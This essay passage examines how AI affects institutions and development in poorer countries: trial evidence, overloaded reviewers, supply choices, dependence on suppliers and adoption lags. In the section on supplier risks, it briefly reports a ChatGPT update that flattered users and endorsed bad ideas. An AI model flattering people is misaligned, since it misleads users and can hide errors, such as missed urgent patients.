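| Kenya's mediation system | Predictive algorithm | Choose a mediator | When mediation ends | Faster assignment |

AI has worked best on narrow tasks with quick feedback. Checking photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease is a very narrow medical task, and clinics in Bangladesh that used AI for it screened nearly 40% more patients a day. Even on such tasks, AI needs suitable working conditions. Another eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data.

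Users also need to be able to reject bad advice, unless very little of the advice is bad. The Kenyan shopkeepers and the Kano health workers both had plenty of advice but struggled to choose from it. Quick feedback can partly make up for this difficulty, since a support agent who passes on a poor suggestion will hear about it from the customer.

Somebody then has to act on the AI's output. In Rwanda, eye patients who got an AI reading of their photographs were 30% more likely to follow a referral than patients who waited for a human to read them. The speed was useful because there was a specialist to go to. In Brazil, teachers who used software to mark essays spent more time discussing the essays with pupils, whose results in a college entrance exam improved. The time saved would not have helped the pupils if the teachers had used it to go home earlier.

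These explanations come from comparing a handful of trials that also differ in country, model and length. Apart from the comparison of two tutors in Türkiye, hardly any varied one condition while keeping the rest the same. A more informative trial would give the same medical AI to clinics with and without regular audits and compare how much patients benefited.

So far, AI has helped weaker users most when a strong organisation has narrowed the task and checked the results. Weaker users have gained less, or even lost, when they had to choose among an AI adviser's suggestions on their own. The results for support agents in the Philippines are encouraging because these agents worked in a developing country and benefited from a large company's records and management. A well-run ministry could perhaps give a public clinic similar help.

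### From a faster task to a richer country

A large gain on one task may barely raise national output. If customer support makes up 1% of a country's economy and every support agent becomes 15% more productive, output rises by only about 0.15%. By official estimates, the Singapore tax authority's chatbot saved taxpayers 11,666 hours in 2024, about what six people work in a year. Most of those taxpayers probably did not spend that time on paid work.

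Amdahl's law limits the gain too. If mediation takes ninety days, finding a Kenyan mediator in one day instead of ten shortens the whole case by only about 9%.

Some of the gains a trial records may come at other people's expense. A shopkeeper who sells 15% more after taking good advice may have attracted customers from the shop next door. The researchers would see a more successful business, although the town was buying no more than before. For total output to rise, the shop would have to serve people at lower cost or sell them something they could not get before.

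Trials can also miss gains, because most of them add AI to an organisation that otherwise stays the same. Penda's clinicians saw the same patients in the same rooms, for roughly the same eleven minutes each. Nobody tested having the clinics use AI to handle simple cases by phone and give the half-hour this freed to a patient with three illnesses.

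## What happens to institutions that receive more than they can process

An organisation in a trial usually gets one AI tool and has enough staff to handle its output. Outside trials, AI output can arrive faster than anyone can check it. This is already happening at some of the most expert institutions in rich countries, so the problem isn't limited to places that lack skill or money.

Suppose an office receives 100 items a week and its staff can check 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week, however good the items are. After a year it stands at 2,080, and the newest item will wait about eight months to be checked. With 55 arrivals a week, the staff would have kept up, so an office can seem to be coping until shortly before it falls behind. AI can double the arrivals within months, but training a new checker may take years.

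Receiving more items can even reduce the number of good ones that get through. Suppose an office used to receive 50 items a week, 40 of them good, and staff checked them all. AI then raises the total to 100, of which 50 are good. Staff have time to check only 60, and because they can't tell good items from bad in advance, they choose at random and find about 30 good ones. That is about ten fewer than before, even though more good items arrive. A reliable way of sorting items beforehand would reverse the loss, because staff could then check all 50 good ones.

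### Software flaws and the people who fix them

Much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Small groups of maintainers, many unpaid, look after it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and lists some of the results in a public ledger.

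In one of several reviews of the ledger, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the public findings. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, there were 5,276, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added about 1,500 findings and about two fixes a week.

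The ledger probably overstates the gap. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that VulnCheck's criticism partly misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the ledger doesn't show repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* gives a newer count, from the end of November, of 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 flaws, which is three times as many repairs as before but still only 12% of the flaws.

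Even Anthropic, a supplier with the strongest models, had too few people to keep up with checking its own output. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Anthropic responded by offering maintainers free scans whose results they could sort themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Both measures shift the work of checking reports from Anthropic to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. His project rejected 19 of the first 34, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. About three-quarters of the reports it had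 decided on were therefore false alarms, although Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. One project is too small a sample to show which figure is more typical, but a maintainer may spend as long on a false alarm as on a real flaw.

Repair is also harder to speed up than discovery. An AI system can draft a repair, but a maintainer still has to check that it doesn't break other people's programs. Meanwhile, somebody else may find the same flaw. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same eight weeks, which means much of the effort of finding them was wasted. The backlog has so far done less damage than one would expect from its size, since VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws.

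Large companies have coped better. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. These companies employ engineers and set their own release dates. A volunteer who maintains a software library at weekends has neither advantage, even if these companies depend on it.

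### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts with results on 372 problems, produced by a model it had not released. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript took two weeks to check, one specialist would need nearly 28 years to check all 722.

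OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). When results build on each other this quickly, a mistake can spread to later papers before anybody has read the first.

Mathematicians can have computers check their proofs, a remedy that most professions lack. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains how to interpret such code. An author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step follows. A person then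 has to check only that the code states the theorem the paper claims to prove, which saves a lot of work when a one-line theorem has a thousand-page proof.

The remaining check can be subtle. In one attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the claim is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A slip that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume so.

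Modern theorems also depend on long chains of definitions. Axiom has used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a much larger machine, lent by Anthropic, to check the company's own proof.

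Mathematics is the best example so far of AI helping to absorb the extra work it creates. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

A proof checker cannot establish who deserves credit for a proof. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI was not following academic norms. The company replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and with the October release it promised better citations and clearer writing.

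Understanding a proof takes even longer than checking it. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the idea elsewhere, and a correct proof may not explain this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding AI's major results, and that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Rushing the checking could also do harm. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about putting mathematics into Lean, but think that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

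### More papers and more ideas to test

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computing usually post new papers on arXiv, an online archive where volunteer moderators look over each submission before it appears. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

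ArXiv has responded by refusing some submissions. In July it announced that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Since October it has limited each author to two new papers a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. The limit is crude, since it can delay one author's excellent third paper while admitting another's poor first one. But moderators can apply it without reading either paper, which is why limits appeal to institutions where judging quality takes a lot of work. ArXiv calls the policy a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

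Some laboratories are accumulating ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI had produced.

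These are scientists' own impressions, and recruiting through online panels may have attracted heavy users of AI. A backlog of hypotheses is also less worrying than a backlog of security flaws. A laboratory that can test five ideas a year is better off choosing them from fifty than from ten, but only if it can tell which are promising. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, so some of the extra ideas may not be the ones science most needs.

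Automated laboratories could eventually increase the number of tests. Stanford's James Zou told Hall that, for now, they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

### Schools that chose to slow down

Some institutions have tried to slow AI's arrival. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils.

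The first argument for the restrictions is that most teachers don't have time to check whether pupils understand the work they hand in. A teacher with 120 pupils would need ten hours to talk to each of them for five minutes about a single essay. Without that check, pupils can get good marks for work that taught them nothing, and the school won't know until an exam. Something like this happened to the pupils in Türkiye who practised with an ordinary chatbot.

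However, a complete ban also excludes AI tutors that give hints, which largely avoided this harm. Nor does a school ban apply at home, where pupils who use a chatbot will have no teacher to show them how. Children whose parents can help them use AI well may gain the most.

A moratorium is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but mainly if the district uses the time. It could test AI tutors that give hints, move more writing into the classroom, and train teachers to spot when a pupil has stopped learning. Otherwise the schools will face the same problem later with more capable chatbots. A ban for younger children is easier to justify, since they are still learning the skills they would need to judge a chatbot's answers.

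### When errors outrun appeals

Long before today's AI, governments were making mistakes faster than people could correct them. Two of the worst cases happened in rich countries with independent courts.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the government often had only a person's annual income from the tax office, so a program spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those with no work, and calculate a debt that did not exist. The person then had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

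Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year. The new system sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Many people paid because they could not work out why the figure was wrong, so most errors never reached an appeal. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government neither challenged them nor stopped the scheme. It did not concede the point in court until late 2019. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

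In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, sometimes over a missing signature. They demanded the whole benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a model helped to select applications for inspection, and it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Parents could appeal, but until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a small mistake could cost them the whole benefit. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. So many parents then sought compensation that the organisation handling their claims fell years behind.

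Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. Robodebt used basic arithmetic, and the Dutch model only scored applications for risk, leaving the decisions to officials. Harsh laws and ministers' determination to recover money also caused much of the harm. A modern AI system could read the payslips and detect that someone's wages had stopped in June. It could also write persuasive, personal explanations to 20,000 people a week of debts they did not owe. With either kind of system, a right of appeal does little to correct errors if people don't know they have a case, or if winning changes nothing for anyone else.

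### Five ways to respond

Institutions that receive more than they can process respond in five main ways, often several at once. Their choice depends largely on whether they can turn work away, whether they face a deadline, and who suffers from a mistake.

| Response | When it tends to occur | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Work keeps arriving and nobody has to decide by a fixed date | People waiting for a decision or a repair |
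| Refusal | The institution controls what it accepts and finds quality expensive to judge | People whose good work it turns away |
| Superficial checking | A deadline or target forces a decision, and mistakes mostly hurt outsiders | People affected by the mistakes |
| New checking tools | Experts can define exactly what counts as correct | Specialists who must check what the tool leaves out |
| Reorganisation | The institution controls its own budget and procedures, and delay hurts it directly | Staff whose jobs change |

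When an institution receives more than it can process, a backlog usually forms first, because nobody has to decide to create one. It is also a fairly reliable sign of overload, because people can count it. Open-source maintainers have backlogs largely because they can't hire more staff and nobody can order them to work faster.

New tools help most when they replace the slowest part of checking. Lean does this for proofs, but no program can yet determine whether a drug will work in a patient. Reorganisation can help in such cases, for example by moving people from proposing ideas to testing them. It takes longer than adopting a new tool, and it needs someone with the authority to reassign staff. Oracle could change its release dates by itself, but a benefits office may need a new law before it can change how people appeal.

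Superficial checking is the hardest to notice because the figures improve. Staff who check 60 items in a 40-hour week spend 40 minutes on each. If their manager orders them to clear all 100, they have 24 minutes for each. The backlog disappears from the monthly report, but the office issues decisions containing errors that staff missed. This is premature load bearing in a well-funded office. The manager could detect it by adding twenty items with known faults to the queue every few months. If staff catch eighteen in January and nine in June, the office isn't keeping up.

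## Whether to supply AI first or build institutions first

A supplier can give a country access to AI in a week, but training people to check its output takes years, so governments and donors have to decide whether to wait. One option is to supply AI now and let its users create demand for better institutions. Another is to build up skills, electricity and data first. A compromise is to supply each AI system along with whatever it needs to be useful.

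### The case for each order

Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, argues that countries should adopt AI quickly. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, heads OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments. He warns that countries that are slow to use AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse, and says they needn't be rich to start. Vietnam and Pakistan, for example, rank near the top in use of agentic tools among the 70 or more countries where people use ChatGPT most.

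That comparison leaves out countries where hardly anyone uses ChatGPT. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it by April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries.

A better argument for early supply is that people find out what they lack by using a tool. A ministry that plans its data systems in advance has to guess which records AI will need. If it gives a few clinics a triage tool now, nurses will soon complain that the tool has no data on which drugs are in stock, and the ministry can start with those records. Mozambique's finance system shows the risk of building first without asking the users.

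Complaints improve an institution only if they reach somebody who can act on them. The economist Albert Hirschman noticed in the 1960s that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, so the railway's managers were under less pressure to improve. Something similar could happen to a clinic if families with smartphones take their questions to a chatbot, because those families may be the ones who would have pressed hardest for a doctor.

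People who would build institutions first can reply that electricity, internet connections and schools are worth having even if AI disappoints. These also take the longest to build, so there is reason to start early. The World Bank tells developing countries to keep investing in them "first and foremost", and reports that nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text. A farmer who can't read can still get help from a talking chatbot, but clerks need to read to check what an AI system has copied from a register. A government without engineers or experienced lawyers may also sign a bad contract and be stuck with it for years.

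If a country builds institutions first, it is hard to decide when they are ready. A country that waited until every ten-year-old could read would wait a generation, and the late-industrialising countries Gerschenkron studied industrialised by finding substitutes for what they lacked.

Supplying AI together with the local support it needs makes the choice of which to provide first less of a problem. A clinic can use a triage tool without waiting for better national institutions, but it may need a charger, a list of drugs and a hospital that accepts its referrals. Malta has tried a simple form of this pairing. According to OpenAI (2026), citizens get a free year of ChatGPT Plus after they complete a University of Malta course on what AI can and can't do.

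A training course is an easy complement to add because a government can offer the same one to everybody. It would do little, though, for a nurse who already knows that the AI's advice is wrong but can't order a blood test. Pairing AI with complements therefore depends on finding out what each place lacks.

### Adopt, adapt, advance in thirty clinics

The World Bank recommends a three-step version of pairing. Countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later advance the technology by building frontier models. Each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. The World Bank emphasizes adaptation most, and thinks frontier models are out of reach for most developing countries in the near future. Meanwhile, it says governments should keep building foundations, test AI before buying it for public services, and use existing laws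 against harms that voluntary standards don't prevent.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) presents this sequence as a way to avoid expensive attempts to copy advanced AI too soon. In the same announcement, Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the bank's report, says that "the window to get this right is narrow". So the sequence is meant to limit how much countries attempt at first without delaying their start.

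The district health office with thirty clinics could use it to introduce AI triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. The conditions in the table are only examples, so an office would have to choose its own, preferably before it starts.

| Step | What the office does | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Tries an existing tool in three clinics that have power and a signal. Nurses record their own decision before they see the tool's. | Over two months, nurses with the tool miss fewer urgent patients than they would have missed alone |
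| Adapt | Fits the tool to national guidelines, the nurses' language and the drugs in stock, and extends it to ten clinics, then thirty | At each extension, the hospital sees referred patients within a day and nurses do not work longer hours |
| Advance | Joins other districts or countries in developing a model | No available model meets a need they share, and they have money to maintain one |

Checking the first condition takes a lot of patients. Three clinics that each see 40 patients a day, 20 days a month, see 2,400 a month. If 2% are urgent, that is 48 people a month. Over two months, the office could tell whether a tool had cut missed cases from 24 to 10 or made no difference. A single clinic would see only 32 urgent patients in that time, so its results would be much less reliable. Somebody also has to find out what happened to the patients who went home. Calling all 2,400 for three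 minutes each would take 120 hours, most of a clerk's month, though an AI system could make many of the calls.

The second condition is needed because the extra load on everyone else is hard to see in a small trial. If each clinic sends one more patient a day to the hospital, a trial in three clinics adds only three patients a day, but a rollout to thirty clinics would add thirty.

In medicine, starting with adoption can also be dangerous. A tool designed for clinics with a laboratory needs some adaptation before nurses elsewhere follow its advice, so in the first step nurses make their own decision before they see that advice. The trials in Nairobi and Kano suggest also checking whether staff follow the tool's good advice and reject the bad.

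### Starting from the problem

In 2012, Matt Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock proposed a different procedure, called problem-driven iterative adaptation, to remedy the copied institutions and excessive loads they had described. People who work in a service agree on a problem that matters to them and break it down into its causes. Someone with authority lets them depart from the usual rules and try several small changes, and they compare results quickly enough to alter the next attempt. They involve many colleagues from the start so that a successful change doesn't depend on one enthusiast.

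In the health office, staff might begin with a problem rather than with triage software: seriously ill children reach the hospital 20 hours after they fall ill. When staff trace some recent cases, they find that families spent nine of those hours at home, six in the clinic's queue and five waiting for transport. Even perfect triage would remove only the six hours in the queue.

The office could then try AI triage in two clinics, have a nurse check the queue every half-hour for danger signs in two others, and pay a local driver to be on call in two more. It would agree in advance to extend a change to five more clinics if the change cuts the delay by at least two hours for two months in a row without lengthening the nurses' day. If checking the queue saves four hours and AI saves five, the office may decide that the extra hour isn't worth a subscription. If it chooses AI, transport becomes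 the longest delay after the time at home, so the next round starts with transport.

The office can conclude from this procedure that AI is the wrong tool, whereas the World Bank's sequence assumes that a country wants some AI. The two fit together well if the office uses the procedure to choose where to try AI and the sequence to decide how much to build.

Problem-driven work has its own weaknesses. The evidence for it comes mostly from case studies. It takes up the time of capable local staff, who are already scarce. Thirty districts may each end up with a different form, which the ministry can't combine. Donors also find the work hard to fund, because nobody can say at the start what the money will buy.

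### What suppliers offer in late 2026

Few governments can choose the order freely, because much depends on what suppliers are willing to provide, and suppliers tend to prefer prepared partners. The World Bank reports that by mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. A strategy may be no more than a copied document. Still, suppliers need a ministry that can explain what it wants, and Rwanda has attracted more than one supplier.

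OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* describes a pilot with the Gates Foundation that begins in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028. According to GeekWire, the AI tools will help with triage, follow-up and referrals, in local languages and in line with national guidelines, so the partners intend to do some of the work of adapting them to local conditions. They have committed up to $50 million in money, technology and technical support, or at most $50,000 per clinic.

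Other laboratories have made similar agreements. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to give teachers in Iceland training and access to Claude, and in February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda on health, education and support for government programmers.

OpenAI for Countries began with infrastructure. In May 2025, OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home, provide a customised ChatGPT and set up a fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026, and said the Emirates would invest in American data centres.

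Hardly any poor country could accept such terms. The programme has since added schools, health, training and cybersecurity, which cost partners much less. Its first education partners included Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan, and OpenAI later added Singapore. None of the education partners OpenAI has named is a low-income country.

Some newer agreements commit neither side to much. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to train civil servants, try AI in public administration and help start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that the memorandum is non-binding and that the two sides have not yet agreed on what each will provide. Chile hasn't tied itself to one supplier, but it has no guarantee of receiving anything.

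The American government promotes exports of complete AI packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and the packages may not include open-weight models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. Training and energy supply, which complement the technology, were optional.

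*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (International Trade Administration, 2026) reports 78 applications by July. In November the Commerce Department, which now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, chose the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages, which will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Selection guarantees neither a loan nor a licence. From 30 November, companies can also apply for support for a single deal without offering every layer.

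In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that Washington may approve only deals that industry would pursue anyway. If so, the programme will do least for countries where companies see little profit.

China's main contribution is models that anyone can download. The World Bank lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi among the models that developing countries can adapt. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their models under licences that allow free commercial use and modification. The developers owe users no support. A clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep patient records on site, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends data to China. A downloaded model still has whatever its developer trained into it, including evasive answers on subjects that are sensitive in China, which matter more for teaching history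 than for clinical work.

China also offers help with complements. In 2024 it sponsored a United Nations resolution on building AI capacity and launched an action plan that promised developing countries training, joint research and cooperation on infrastructure. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. These are diplomatic offers, so a health ministry would still have to negotiate any project.

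### What a supplier can change

Countries import vaccines and fuel as well as AI, but they can keep some in store. A hosted AI service can stop within minutes.

A supplier may cut off service for reasons unrelated to the customer's own government. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. Neither India nor the United States had done so. Nayara's staff lost access to their email, and Microsoft restored the service after Nayara went to court.

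The risk from prices develops more slowly. AI has become much cheaper to use, but a free trial can get people used to a service that somebody later has to pay for. The Miami Herald reports that ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and that Malta has about 574,250 people, so a second year for everyone would cost roughly $138 million at that price. Malta would surely negotiate a discount, and many people won't take the course, but the government will be bargaining after its citizens have come to rely on the service.

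A supplier can also change a model without warning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company reversed the change within days. If a triage tool started agreeing with nurses more often, they might like it better even as it missed more urgent cases. Developers who pay for API access can often keep using a specific version of a model, but only until the supplier retires it.

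Finally, suppliers may keep their strongest models to themselves or share them with only a few partners, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. An older model may do triage well enough, but the restriction matters a great deal to a government defending its computers against attackers who have a better model.

### Three ways to depend less

| Remedy | If the service stops | If the price rises | If the model changes | If the best model is withheld | Main cost |
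|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several interchangeable suppliers | Helps, unless one law binds them all | Helps in bargaining | Helps if the office tests regularly | Helps if a rival sells an equal | Testing and keeping data portable |
| Open weights | The office keeps its copy | Costs are mostly its own | The copy stays the same | Little help | Hardware, power and engineers |
| National model | The country keeps it | Costs are mostly its own | The country decides | Little help, unless the country reaches the frontier | Chips, data, researchers and repeated training |

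Keeping several suppliers is the cheapest remedy for most offices. The World Bank advises countries to make sure their systems work with more than one provider. The health office would have to own its records and instructions, and keep a set of past cases with known outcomes for testing any model. If the medical officer spent five minutes on each of 500 cases, preparing the set would take about 42 hours.

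The suppliers also have to be independent of one another. Malta lets people who pass the course choose between ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Copilot, but Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models. Even competing American companies would have to obey the same export ban.

Open weights offer better protection against a ban, but one district may be too small to use them economically. Thirty clinics that each see 40 patients a day on 250 days a year have 300,000 visits. At the four cents per patient that Penda's model cost, a hosted service would cost $12,000 a year. If a server, its electricity and part of an engineer's salary cost $30,000 a year, an open model would be cheaper only above 750,000 visits, or two and a half such districts. A ministry could easily reach that number with one server for the whole country, as long as the clinics' connections were reliable.

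The best open models trail the strongest closed ones by some months, which matters little for most public services. A greater worry is that developers may stop publishing open models. The World Bank finds that the share of newly released "notable" models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Nobody can take back a copy that a ministry has already downloaded, but that copy will become outdated.

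A national model gives a country the most control over languages and values, and can be relatively cheap if it builds on an existing model. Singapore's SEA-LION models, for example, adapt foreign open models to Southeast Asian languages. Training a frontier model from scratch costs billions of dollars, and even then the country would probably run it on imported chips.

Washington can restrict those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their activities. A Malaysian company building a national data centre therefore needs a licence, while an American company building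 one in Malaysia may not. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) stated that Qatar could buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. Access to computing evidently depends on a country's relations with Washington as well as its money, so a country that builds a national model to avoid depending on an AI company can end up depending on the American government.

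For triage, the health office could reasonably use a hosted model, test a second supplier's model every few months, and ask the ministry to keep an open model ready for emergencies. Nurses should also work without the system one day a month. The clinics would lose about a twentieth of the system's benefit, but the office would find out whether they could manage if the service stopped.

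## How long poorer countries may lag and what the lag would cost

Even an office in a poorer country that chooses its AI suppliers well may start using AI years after a hospital in Boston does. The delay costs more if the leading economies grow fast during it, so estimating the cost requires their growth rate as well as the length of the delay.

### Eight years or two

Fink and colleagues, who estimated when 31 technologies reached each country, also fitted trend lines to the results. For developing economies and technologies of every age, the line is

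ln(lag) = 4.538 − 0.0122 × (year of invention − 1820).

The adoption lag is about 1.2% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. Extending the line to generative AI, which we date to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives 202 in the bracket, 2.07 on the right-hand side, and a lag of about 8 years.

For technologies invented after 1990, the line is much steeper:

ln(lag) = 11.53 − 0.0544 × (year of invention − 1820).

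This gives 1.7 years for an invention date of 2022.

The first equation gives an implausible result when compared with the matching line for advanced economies. That line starts lower but falls more slowly, and it gives a lag of 10 years for 2022, which would mean that poor countries get AI two years before rich ones. The two lines cross at about 1980, so the equation is a poor guide to anything invented since then, even if it describes the previous two centuries well.

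The second equation doesn't have this problem, since the matching line for advanced economies gives about one year. But it rests on only 78 estimates, all for 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. These came within 18 years of one another, and each could use masts built for an earlier network. A trend across three such similar technologies is weak evidence about advanced AI, which is very different from them.

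Both equations also cover only when a technology arrives in a country. AI has already arrived faster than they predict, since people in nearly every country tried ChatGPT within days of its release. But two countries can have the same arrival date even if a clinic in one will consult AI for most of its patients in 2035 and a clinic in the other never will.

### What a ten-year delay would do to incomes

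Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, estimates the cost of a later delay, the one before poorer countries use AI to produce things. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f),

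where K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers. A country can build more machines much faster than it can raise more workers. The more tasks machines do, the less a shortage of people holds output back, so growth speeds up as f rises.

In the leading economies, f follows an S-shaped curve that flattens once only the hardest tasks remain. In the central case, this takeoff lasts 15 years, by the end of which every task is automated and the economy is growing at 18% a year, a rate taken from work by Korinek and Suh. Poorer countries follow the same curve D years later.

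D depends on what machines cost compared with workers. An employer automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Suppose machines are ten times more expensive relative to labour in a poor country than in a rich one. Employers there have to wait until machines have become ten times cheaper still. If the cost of machines halves every h years and the cost disadvantage is R, the wait is

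D = h × log₂(R).

The base-2 logarithm counts the halvings. A tenfold fall takes 3.3 of them, so with h at three years D is about 10.

Coefficient Giving also gives a stylised example that implies a longer wait. A worker costs $65,000 a year in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. Even if a robot costs the same in both cities, its price has to fall by a factor of 32.5 before replacing a worker is as worthwhile in Lilongwe as it was in Seattle. That takes about five halvings, or 15 years if the price halves every three years. The central figure of ten years rests less on this formula than on a judgement about past technologies, such as smartphones, which took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa.

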